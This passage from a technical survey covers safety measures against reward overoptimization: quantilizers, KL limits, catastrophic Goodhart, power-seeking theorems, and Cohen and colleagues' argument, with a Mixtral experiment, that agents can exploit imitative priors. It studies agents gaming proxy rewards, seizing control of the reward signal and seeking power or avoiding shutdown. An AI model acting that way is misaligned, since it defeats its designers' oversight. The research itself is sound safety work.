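*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2025) uses inference to search for failures. Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces it during training, so these corrections become less frequent as bad answers become rarer. A failure that occurs once in a million answers may never appear in training, but would still occur many times across billions of user queries.

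RePULSe trains a second model to sample from a distribution proportional to π(x)·exp(−r(x)/β), where π is the current language model. The sign error in 2019 produced the same target, except with the original model in place of the current one. RePULSe, however, trains the main model to give the low-scoring samples lower probability. The second model learns by minimizing the forward KL divergence, because it should cover many kinds of failure instead of concentrating on one.

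In a small test, the researchers trained DistilGPT2 to complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and calculated the exact probability that the output contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little progress. RePULSe reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward. In larger tests with SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B, RePULSe achieved a better balance between average reward and the frequency of very low scores. It also appeared to resist adversarial prompts better, though that test used only ten prompts.

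These results depend on training for long enough. RePULSe spends half of its samples on the second model, so the main model gets half as many updates. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to converge, it did much worse than standard methods given the same total number of samples. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the second model learns to produce harmful text, so a more capable version would be dangerous to release or lose control of.

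In the larger tests, the same reward model guided training and determined which outputs counted as bad. RePULSe can therefore make a bad answer rarer if the reward model gives it a low score. It does not protect against the exploit in the three-answer example, which has the highest proxy reward, so a search for low scores would find it last.

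## What a limit on departure from the prior guarantees

A limit on departure from the prior covers even exploits that nobody has thought of, whereas searching for low scores and checking the reward against known answers help only with errors that somebody can recognize. How well the limit works depends on how it measures departure. The KL divergence depends on a behaviour's rarity only through the logarithm, so it can stay small while a rare disaster becomes thousands of times more likely. Limiting the ratio of a behaviour's probability under the policy to its probability under the prior prevents this.

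### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent with such a limit, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. The agent ranks the prior's behaviours by expected reward and samples from the best fraction q, keeping their relative prior probabilities. With q = 0.1, it always does something from the top 10% of what the prior would do. At q = 1, it follows the prior. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) notes that as q goes to zero, the agent chooses the best behaviour that the prior ever produces. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, suggests a prior that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them, which makes the agent a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

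A quantilizer's policy is a Bayesian posterior, conditioned on "success", which means that the behaviour belongs to the best fraction q. The policy involves no exponential or temperature, and doubling every reward doesn't change it because only the ranking matters.

The guarantee follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let A be an event with prior probability q, and let D be any other event, such as a disaster. Then

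P(D | A) = P(D and A)/P(A) ≤ P(D)/q

because D and A together cannot be more probable than D alone. The proof makes no assumption about the reward. If several behaviours tie at the boundary of the best fraction, the agent includes only part of their probability, and Carey proves that the limit still holds.

This also limits the damage from a bad reward. Suppose that the proxy reward never understates the true value of a behaviour, and that it overstates it by k on average under the prior. No behaviour becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the average overstatement can grow to at most k/q, and

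E[true value] ≥ E[proxy reward] − k/q

In the three-answer example, the exploit has a prior probability of 0.001 and the proxy overstates its value by 7, so k is 0.007.

| Fraction q | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the prior) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 1.01 | 0.94 |
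| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | −5.0 |

The true value equals the guaranteed minimum in every row, because the reward is wrong about only one answer, and that answer is always in the top fraction. At q = 0.1 the quantilizer does better than any policy considered so far for this example, but that is because the good answer and the exploit happen to make up exactly 10% of the prior, which a designer would not know in advance. Below q = 0.006, the true value is negative.

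Taylor also proved that the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward of any policy that makes no behaviour more than 1/q times as likely as under the prior. It raises the behaviours with the highest proxy reward to that limit, one after another, until the probabilities sum to one. A policy that exceeds the limit for some behaviour has a weaker guarantee, because all the error in the reward might be in that behaviour.

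The guarantee depends on the proxy never understating the true value. Carey extends the guarantee to proxies that may understate the true value by up to c, and the guaranteed minimum falls by a further c·(1 − q)/q. For q = 0.01 and c = 1 this is 99, which would make the guarantee useless in most applications. The loss is large because understated values for common behaviour can cancel a huge overstatement elsewhere and leave the average error under the prior unchanged. If the proxy can understate without limit but overstate only by a fixed amount, either pure maximization or pure imitation has the best guarantee, and the quantilizer's is worse. If neither kind of error has a limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

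Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. A car rewarded for how far right it was stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. A hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. A pinball player rewarded for its score kept the ball bouncing indefinitely between two bumpers instead of playing normally, as the designer wanted. On all three tasks, agents that maximized the proxy scored badly on the true reward, and quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better.

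A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Only the pinball task met the condition for the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the agent samples exactly from the top fraction of the prior, but these agents were neural networks that imitated a limited set of recorded games. The top 1% of the 3,835 robot demonstrations is only 38 demonstrations.

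GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of writing on the subject, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a 2026 discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a contributor who has proposed risk-averse AI systems says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Yet an engineer can get the guarantee without training if the prior is a model that produces whole answers. The engineer draws N answers from the model, ranks them, and picks one at random from the best k. No answer becomes more than N/k times as likely as under the prior, because each draw is selected with probability at most 1/k. Best-of-n sampling is the case k = 1. The open problem is to build the same limit into the weights of a model that acts in one attempt.

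### Three limits on the same disaster

For bounded rewards, the target distribution has the ceiling given in the first section. It holds because Z, as an average of exp(r/β) under the prior, is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest possible reward:

π*(x)/π0(x) = exp(r(x)/β)/Z ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/β)

A policy comes close to this ceiling when a rare behaviour earns the highest reward and nearly everything else earns the lowest.

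A KL budget sets no ceiling on the ratio, but it does limit the probability of any one event. If the prior probability of a disaster is p, a policy that causes it with probability a must have a divergence of at least

a·log(a/p) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − p))

The policy has exactly this divergence if it keeps the prior's proportions among the disastrous behaviours and among the harmless ones. For a disaster with a prior probability of one in a million, the worst cases are:

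| Limit | Highest possible probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Target distribution with a reward range of 10β | about 2.2% |
| KL divergence of at most 10 nats | about 76% |

Ten nats is a realistic limit, since Ziegler and colleagues held the divergence near that level when they trained GPT-2 on sentiment. That limit would not have prevented their model from doing something terrible, but this does not mean it was likely to, because the reward would first have had to favour such behaviour.

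A KL limit gives a weaker guarantee than the quantilizer even when both allow the same KL divergence from the prior. The quantilizer in the table moves less far from the prior than the policy it is compared with, and its divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. Another policy limited only to the same 4.6 nats can still cause the disaster 38% of the time. A chi-squared limit gives a guarantee between the two. The quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is 99, and a policy limited only to that value can cause the disaster 1% of the time.

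### Guarantees over many steps

These limits apply to each choice the agent makes. If a quantilizer selects a complete plan, the limit covers the whole plan. Many real agents choose one action at a time, and then the factors for each action multiply across the sequence.

Suppose the disaster requires three actions in a row, each with a prior probability of 1%, so that the prior probability of all three is one in a million. An agent that quantilizes over complete plans with q = 0.01 can make the sequence at most 100 times as likely, which limits it to one in 10,000 attempts. An agent that quantilizes each action separately with the same q can make each one 100 times as likely, so it may carry out all three every time. Limits on each token of a language model's output compound in the same way. If no token may become more than twice as likely, a passage of 24 tokens can still become 16.8 million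 times as likely.

Factors multiply across steps, so to hold a task of 100 steps to a total factor of 100, the agent could make an action at most 1.047 times as likely at each step. This corresponds to q = 0.955, so the agent would do little more than avoid the worst 4.5% of actions. KL limits add across steps, so a limit of 0.1 nats per step allows 10 nats over 100 steps, enough for the 76% in the table. For the target distribution, the reward ranges of the steps also add, so 100 steps with a range of 0.1β each allow the same factor of 22,000 as one choice with a range of 10β.

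Repetition weakens the guarantee even when each task is a separate choice. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster on each task, it has a 63% chance of causing at least one over 10,000 tasks. An agent that follows the prior, with a one in a million chance per task, has a 1% chance over the same number of tasks. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where the prior's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

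In environments with a finite number of states, a designer can place the limit on how often the agent visits each state over the whole task, relative to the prior. This prevents the factors from multiplying, but the agent must then plan its visits in advance.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes a simpler approach for an agent whose observed rewards may be wrong in some states. The agent walks at random until it has seen every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If 50 states pass the threshold and the reward is wrong in one of them, the agent has only a 2% chance of settling in that one. The paper proves a bound on the average reward the agent loses over time. The approach doesn't protect against irreversible harm, because the agent visits every dangerous state while exploring.

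### When reward errors have heavy tails

The ceiling for the target distribution requires bounded rewards. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that without such a bound, a KL penalty may give no protection at all. What matters is how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, that is, if

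exp(s·x)·P(X > x) → ∞ for every s > 0

Power laws are heavy-tailed, and so are financial returns. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

An exploit might have a proxy reward of one million and a prior probability of one in a million. If the policy raises this probability to one in a thousand, it adds about 1,000 to the mean proxy reward. The divergence from the prior is only about 0.006 nats, because the policy still behaves like the prior in 999 cases out of a thousand. If another exploit has a proxy reward of one billion and a prior probability of one in ten billion, the policy can instead raise that probability to one in a million. This also adds about 1,000 to the mean, with a divergence of about 0.000008 nats.

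The general proof has the same form. Choose a large threshold t, and raise the total probability of all rewards above t to c/t. Each of these rewards is at least t, so in the limit the mean rises by at least c. The KL divergence is at most roughly

(c/t)·log(1/P(X > t))

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, a policy can reach any proxy reward, however high, with a divergence as small as we like. If P(X > t) were exp(−t), the logarithm would equal t and the divergence would approach c nats, so each extra unit of reward would require about one nat.

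Kwa and colleagues show that the result also applies to language models, because a model that chooses one token at a time can produce any distribution over complete texts. They call the failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. If the errors are heavy-tailed but the true value is light-tailed, such a policy has no more true value than the prior in the limit, and it may have much less. If the exploit does damage in proportion to its score, the policy in the first example loses about 1,000 in true value, while the KL divergence is still 0.006 nats.

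With a heavy-tailed reward, there is also no posterior. For any x, the constant Z is at least

exp(x/β)·P(r > x)

Setting s = 1/β in the definition of a heavy tail shows that this expression grows without limit. Z is therefore infinite at every temperature β, and no rescaling can turn π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) into probabilities that add up to one. The regularized objective J also has no maximum, because its upper bound, β·log Z, is infinite.

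A real language model produces texts of limited length, so there are finitely many of them and Z is always finite. This makes the posterior well defined, but it doesn't ensure that the prior protects against an exploit. With a reward range of one million and β = 1, the posterior can give a text up to exp(1,000,000) times its prior probability. If all other rewards are near zero, the exploit gets practically all of the posterior probability.

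The KL guarantee from Brekelmans and colleagues also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. The chi-squared guarantee holds if the errors have finite variance, and the quantilizer guarantee requires only a finite mean. In the example with one exploit worth a million, the exploit contributes 1 to the mean proxy reward under the prior and at most 100 under a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

A designer can prevent the failure by bounding the reward, but this may create another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose actual profits are heavy-tailed. A bounded reward would give the agent no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

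The theorem shows that harmful low-KL policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that reward and divergence will more likely both grow very large. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. They argue that once severe exploits supply most of the reward, a policy gains more by giving up quality in its other answers than by exploiting less often. They support this with a simple model of the trade-off but do not prove it.

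### When errors have light tails

The outlook is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if the true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The reason is that the exponential of a sum is a product. Write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Then

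exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β)·exp(X/β)

If V and X are independent under the prior, they remain independent under the target, and V has exactly the distribution it would have had with a perfect reward. Suppose that both are normal with mean zero, V with variance 1 and X with variance 4. The average true value is then 1/β and the average proxy reward is 5/β. The agent gets only a fifth of the improvement that its score suggests, which is the slower but continuing rise that Gao and colleagues expected from independent normal noise. (The argument needs Z to stay finite as β falls. Normal distributions meet this condition, but a tail that shrinks like exp(−x) does not once β is 1 or less, although it counts as light.)

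Independence is the doubtful assumption. In the three-answer example, all of the error is in the worst answer's score. Kwa and colleagues also show that it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true value. In their example, the true value has a standard normal distribution, and the error has variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. If we select for very high scores, nearly all of the selected cases come from the middle range, where large errors are possible, and the average true value stops rising. The paper says this average approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because cases near the top of the range need a slightly smaller error to pass, but the conclusion is the same.

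Conditioning on a threshold, as a quantilizer does, gives a similar contrast. When the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, one somewhat heavier than the basic definition of heavy-tailed requires, the average true value returns to its prior level as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high total almost always comes from a very large error. If the error's tail is light enough, the average true value instead grows without limit.

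A small example shows how this affects the choice of q. Suppose the true value is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and in one case in a thousand an unrelated fault adds an enormous, variable amount to the score. When cases are ranked by score, the top half has an average true value of 0.998 and the top 1% has an average of 0.9. The top 0.1% consists entirely of faults, so its average is 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 is therefore no better or worse than the prior in this example.

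To find out which kind of tail real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. On random sequences of tokens, the Pythia model's scores were roughly normal and Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic prior, Starling's scores were also roughly normal.

Random samples give little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.4 nats and gain only about 0.02 in mean reward. Selecting ordinary texts with good scores would raise mean reward far more for the same divergence.

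Light-tailed scores are evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed, and no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. If the errors in reward models are light-tailed, the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely cause is dependence between error and true value, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. They conclude that in either case the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

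### Power-seeking under soft choice

A common worry about maximizers is that almost any goal gives them a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that this tendency is not specific to maximizers, so an agent that samples instead may also have it. By seeking power they mean, roughly, moving to situations from which many outcomes are still possible.

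Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer survives in four of them, because death has the highest utility in only two. A softmax agent selects each outcome with a probability proportional to exp(utility/T). At a temperature of T = 1, it behaves much the same way as the maximizer, surviving at least 99.3% of the time under the same four assignments and 0.7% of the time under the other two.

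The general theorem is that if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another (the two fruits count as two copies of death), then at least n times as many such reassignments (permutations) of any utility function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for softmax choice at any temperature, picking the best of k random options, choosing at random among outcomes above a threshold, quantilizers, and even agents that minimize utility. A further theorem covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options.

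"Favour" means only that the agent is more likely to choose the larger set, even if only slightly. As the temperature goes to infinity, the softmax agent survives two thirds of the time under every assignment, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. An agent that ignores utility and picks an outcome at random also satisfies the theorem. With a threshold of 3, the agent always survives if death has utility 0, and otherwise it chooses between death and one fruit with equal probability. The theorem therefore doesn't show that soft choice leads to power-seeking as often or as strongly as maximization does.

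The results for softmax and quantilizing choice also assume a uniform prior over the available options, which makes power-seeking common from the start because more outcomes require it. The prior in control as inference need not be uniform. Suppose it gives death a probability of 99.8% and each fruit 0.1%. This would be perverse in a game, but a designer might want something like it if the larger set of outcomes required an agent to resist shutdown. At a temperature of 1, the agent favours death under four of the six assignments, the reverse of the earlier result. When death has utility 5 and one fruit has 10, the agent survives only 13% of the time. The reversal lasts until the temperature falls below about 0.72, where a difference of 5 in utility outweighs prior odds of 998 to 1.

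For a quantilizer, the ratio limit holds whatever the utility function is. If one in a million actions drawn from the prior seizes control of some resource, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes such an action at most once in 10,000 attempts, even under a utility function that values nothing else. MIRI makes the same argument about delegation. An agent that only needs a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if building one is rare under its prior. Both arguments depend on the prior accurately reflecting how rare such acts are.

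Turner and Tadepalli's argument applies only to a system whose behaviour a designer can redirect from one outcome to another by changing its parameters, and they do not claim to have proved that trained agents will seek power. Weak learners often can't be redirected in this way. Deep Q-learning, an early algorithm for Atari games, never gets out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so rewarding it for objects in other rooms cannot change where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be easier to redirect and therefore more prone to seek power.

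## When the prior is a learned imitation of people

Limiting how far an agent departs from the prior protects people only if the prior is right about which acts are rare. A language model trained to predict human writing gives some probability to things the writers would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a capable agent will exploit this, so it can act in ways the writers wouldn't even when a KL penalty keeps it close to the imitation.

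### Close to the model, far from the people

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and a model of this person takes it one time in a thousand. The divergence from person to model, KL(person, model), is only 0.001 nats, because it averages over the actions the person does take, and the model only slightly underestimates the probability of those. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does.

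Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two points that are both near a third must be near each other. The example shows that KL divergence does not obey this rule, and the same is true when the divergences are finite. If the person would take the action one time in a billion, an agent that takes it half of the time is 2.8 nats from the model and 9.7 nats from the person. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same problem. Its maximum probability of taking the action would be one in ten million if it were based on the person, but it is one in ten when based on the model.

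Predictive training minimizes the forward divergence, from people to model, which hardly penalizes a model for assigning probability to things people don't do. Cohen and colleagues point out that a small divergence in this direction is typically all we can expect from an imitation.

### Why a careful imitator keeps strange possibilities open

The problem may not disappear as imitators improve, because the paper's main theorem applies to an ideal imitator that no computer can run exactly. This imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable way of predicting a sequence. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler hypotheses, which have shorter programs, start with more weight. The imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes people's actions, and its own prediction is the weighted average of all the programs'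 predictions, called the mixture.

Any program p that has predicted the people well can be turned into a second program, p′, which runs p until a particular event first happens, and from then on searches for a policy with nearly maximal reward and follows it. The event could be that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. A programmer must add descriptions of the event and the reward function, a number that sets how much reward is enough, and a little code to connect them. These additions total Δ bits.

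Because p′ is at most Δ bits longer than p, it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of p. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data about people can separate them. When the event does happen, the ratio of their weights is still what it was at the start. The same holds for every program in the mixture, and therefore the programs that switch to maximizing reward have a combined share of at least 2^(−Δ). If π* is the policy they switch to, the mixture gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under π*. Taking logarithms,

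KL(π*, mixture) ≤ Δ·log 2

in nats. For a Δ of 100 bits this is 69 nats, whether π* goes on to take ten actions or ten million. (The paper's printed statement divides by log 2 where its proof implies multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is still true.)

The bound does not depend on the character of the people being imitated. Even if they would never behave like π*, the imitator has no data on how they act after this event, so it cannot rule out that they would. If a policy with nearly maximal reward fits within a KL budget, the best policy within that budget earns at least as much. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with settings where every policy with nearly maximal reward is unacceptable, for example because the only way to secure maximal reward permanently is to take control of the reward signal away from the designers. Because divergence adds up over time, the agent can imitate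 people and use almost none of its KL budget until something unprecedented happens, then use the rest.

How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ, which the theorem doesn't specify. One hundred characters of ordinary program code take up 800 bits, or 555 nats, far more than the roughly 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a short text. But an agent allowed 0.1 nats per action accumulates 555 nats in about 5,500 actions, so the argument applies much better to long-running agents than to a model that writes one answer.

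This result also reverses the usual association between inference and mildness. The imitator constrains the agent only weakly because, as a perfect Bayesian reasoner, it keeps every hypothesis that the evidence has not excluded. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers who want a prior to restrain an agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation.

They also considered replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, and found it much worse. Under a total variation limit of 0.01, an agent can take a forbidden action 1% of the time even if the prior is a perfect copy of a person who never takes it, whereas any finite limit on KL divergence would rule that action out. They also prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more probable than they were under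 the prior are those that maximize expected reward.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound either. More data help only indirectly, by leaving fewer simple events that the imitator hasn't seen. Once it has seen how people behave after an event, that event can no longer trigger a switch, so p′ has to specify a more complicated event. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that happened for the first time in your second month of life, which was probably much simpler.

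They prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "the number of steps reaches T", because some very large numbers have very short descriptions. For example, after a million steps the count has yet to reach ten million, and after a trillion it has yet to reach ten trillion. A program can specify each of these powers of ten by its exponent, which rises from 7 to 13, or from three binary digits to four. A millionfold increase in data therefore makes the event about one bit more complex, which adds 0.7 nats to the penalty for switching.

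The proposition allows the event to lie arbitrarily far in the future, possibly long after the agent has stopped running. It therefore matters in practice only if something both simple and new happens during the agent's lifetime. The paper's evidence that this will often happen is an analogy with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher that falls silent

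Real language models are not Solomonoff inductors. The paper cites an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a Solomonoff inductor's preference for short programs. It does not take this for granted, and tests whether an agent could exploit a real model's tendency to continue simple patterns.

The prior was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's. A small classifier rated how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward after each reply. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

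The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence, but couldn't find a good setting. Once the agent discovered a strategy with enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. They instead built a network that could not exceed a set limit on total KL divergence per episode, and gradually raised that limit during training to either 10 or 20 nats.

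With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Silent exchanges take up only a few tokens, so many more of them fit into an episode, and their total score is higher than a few cheerful replies would get. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, it had too few to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used most of them trying to produce silence and partly succeeded.

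GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts. Its preferences had margins of error of up to about five percentage points:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

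These figures come from three agents per budget. The researchers trained a fourth agent with a 10-nat budget but discarded it because it earned much less reward than the others.

Ten nats corresponds to a rarity of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent is more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral imitates, although it is within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is a guess about human conversation, since nobody measured the agent's divergence from people. Some of the probability Mixtral gives to silence may also be correct, because a sixth silence is quite likely in a real transcript where the teacher has already been silent five times. If Mixtral makes a mistake, it is probably in giving too high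 a probability to the start of the silence.

The experiment doesn't test one step of the theory. In the theorem, the new behaviour is simple because "maximize this reward" is a short instruction. The silence seen in the experiment is simple for other reasons and happens to score well. The paper acknowledges this, and also that both Mixtral and the training method were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. It still suggests that the result helps explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

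### Total divergence and divergence per token

In the transcripts, the agent incurred most of its KL penalty in the first few replies. Suppose the prior assigns a probability of 1 in 22,000 to starting a pattern of silence, and then a probability of 99.9% to continuing it at each turn. Starting the pattern adds 10 nats to the penalty, and a hundred further silences add 0.1 nats in total. A teacher who departed from the prior in a new, unpredictable way at each of a hundred turns, adding 1 nat each time, would accumulate 100 nats.

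An average per token does not show this difference. The researchers retrained their agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token but did not make the agents behave more like the base model. The 10-nat agents were silent in about the same fraction of replies as before. The 20-nat agents were silent in a larger fraction, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens and one of 10 nats over 256 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but only the larger budget is enough for reliable silence.

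Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence. This matters most for agents on long tasks, because a constant limit per token allows more total divergence as the task gets longer, while a single switch requires no more divergence than it would on a short task.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy changes the prior and keeps the KL penalty. It uses the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Like the ideal imitator, this one keeps many models of the person and weights them by Bayes' rule. It then takes the lowest probability that any credible model gives to each action, instead of averaging the models' predictions. A model is credible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models that are at least as probable, including itself. The lowest probabilities usually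 add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

With two credible models of equal weight, the calculation might look like this:

| | Ordinary reply | Unusual reply | Harmful reply | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% | |
| Model B | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Bayesian average | 75% | 24.95% | 0.05% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 70% | 19.9% | 0% | 10.1% |

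An agent that always gives the harmful reply has a KL divergence of 7.6 nats from the Bayesian average, but an infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator. The average gives an action some probability if any model in it does. The pessimistic imitator takes the minimum over credible models, so it excludes an action if even one of them assigns it zero probability. The programs that switch to maximizing reward are still in the ideal imitator's mixture, but they can no longer make an action possible if the true model of the person rules it out.

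The guarantee follows directly. If the true model is among the credible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Replacing the person's probabilities with smaller ones can only increase the divergence, so for any policy π,

KL(π, pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π, person)

A budget relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget relative to the person. Ordinary imitation did not guarantee this. The true model remains credible at all times with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

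The agent must be allowed to refuse to act, because sometimes no policy is close to the pessimistic imitator. A designer can give unfinished tasks a score of zero, so that the agent acts on its own whenever its budget allows and otherwise calls on a person.

An imitator that always asked for help would be perfectly safe but useless, so the theory also needs a limit on how often the imitator asks. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step, over an infinite lifetime, has a finite expected value. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this. The imitator would then make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps, and by the end of them it would be asking about once every thousand steps. The proof covers the imitator acting by itself, but an agent that pursues reward may steer into less familiar situations and need help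 more often.

The paper illustrates the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching his or her tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the travel agent, one of which was correct. Over 32,768 steps, some 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The formal bounds guarantee far less than this. With the example's settings, the theorem limits the sum of the cubes to about 10⁵⁰, although the sum could not exceed 32,768 in any case. The paper describes the bound's steep dependence on α and w as a weakness and leaves open whether it can be improved.

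The guarantee also requires that one of the models be exactly right about the person. No model of a human being meets this condition. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda hope that a good approximation would be enough, but they do not prove it. The designer must choose α well below the true model's initial weight, which nobody knows. Nobody has a practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator for anything like a language model, either. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained networks might replace the set of credible models, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the networks cover all the relevant hypotheses.

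### Later attempts and replies

The closest thing to a working version combines several models without claiming that they represent all hypotheses. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) assume that at least s out of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and calculates that output's probability under all k models. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it produces nothing. They prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, whatever the definition of "unsafe".

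Suppose two of three models must be safe, and one model gives an output a probability of 0.5 while the others give it one in a million. The algorithm accepts that output about six times in a million. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its images. The algorithm never returned such an image, and it returned nothing 37% of the time when allowed one attempt but never when allowed four. The test was easy because the source that hid the number gave all its probability to a single image that the other two would almost never produce.

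Kalai and colleagues warn that on long texts even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the algorithm almost always produces nothing. Agreement between models is also evidence about people only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, so the method would do little about the silent teacher if every model had learned from similar text and overestimated the probability of silence to a similar degree.

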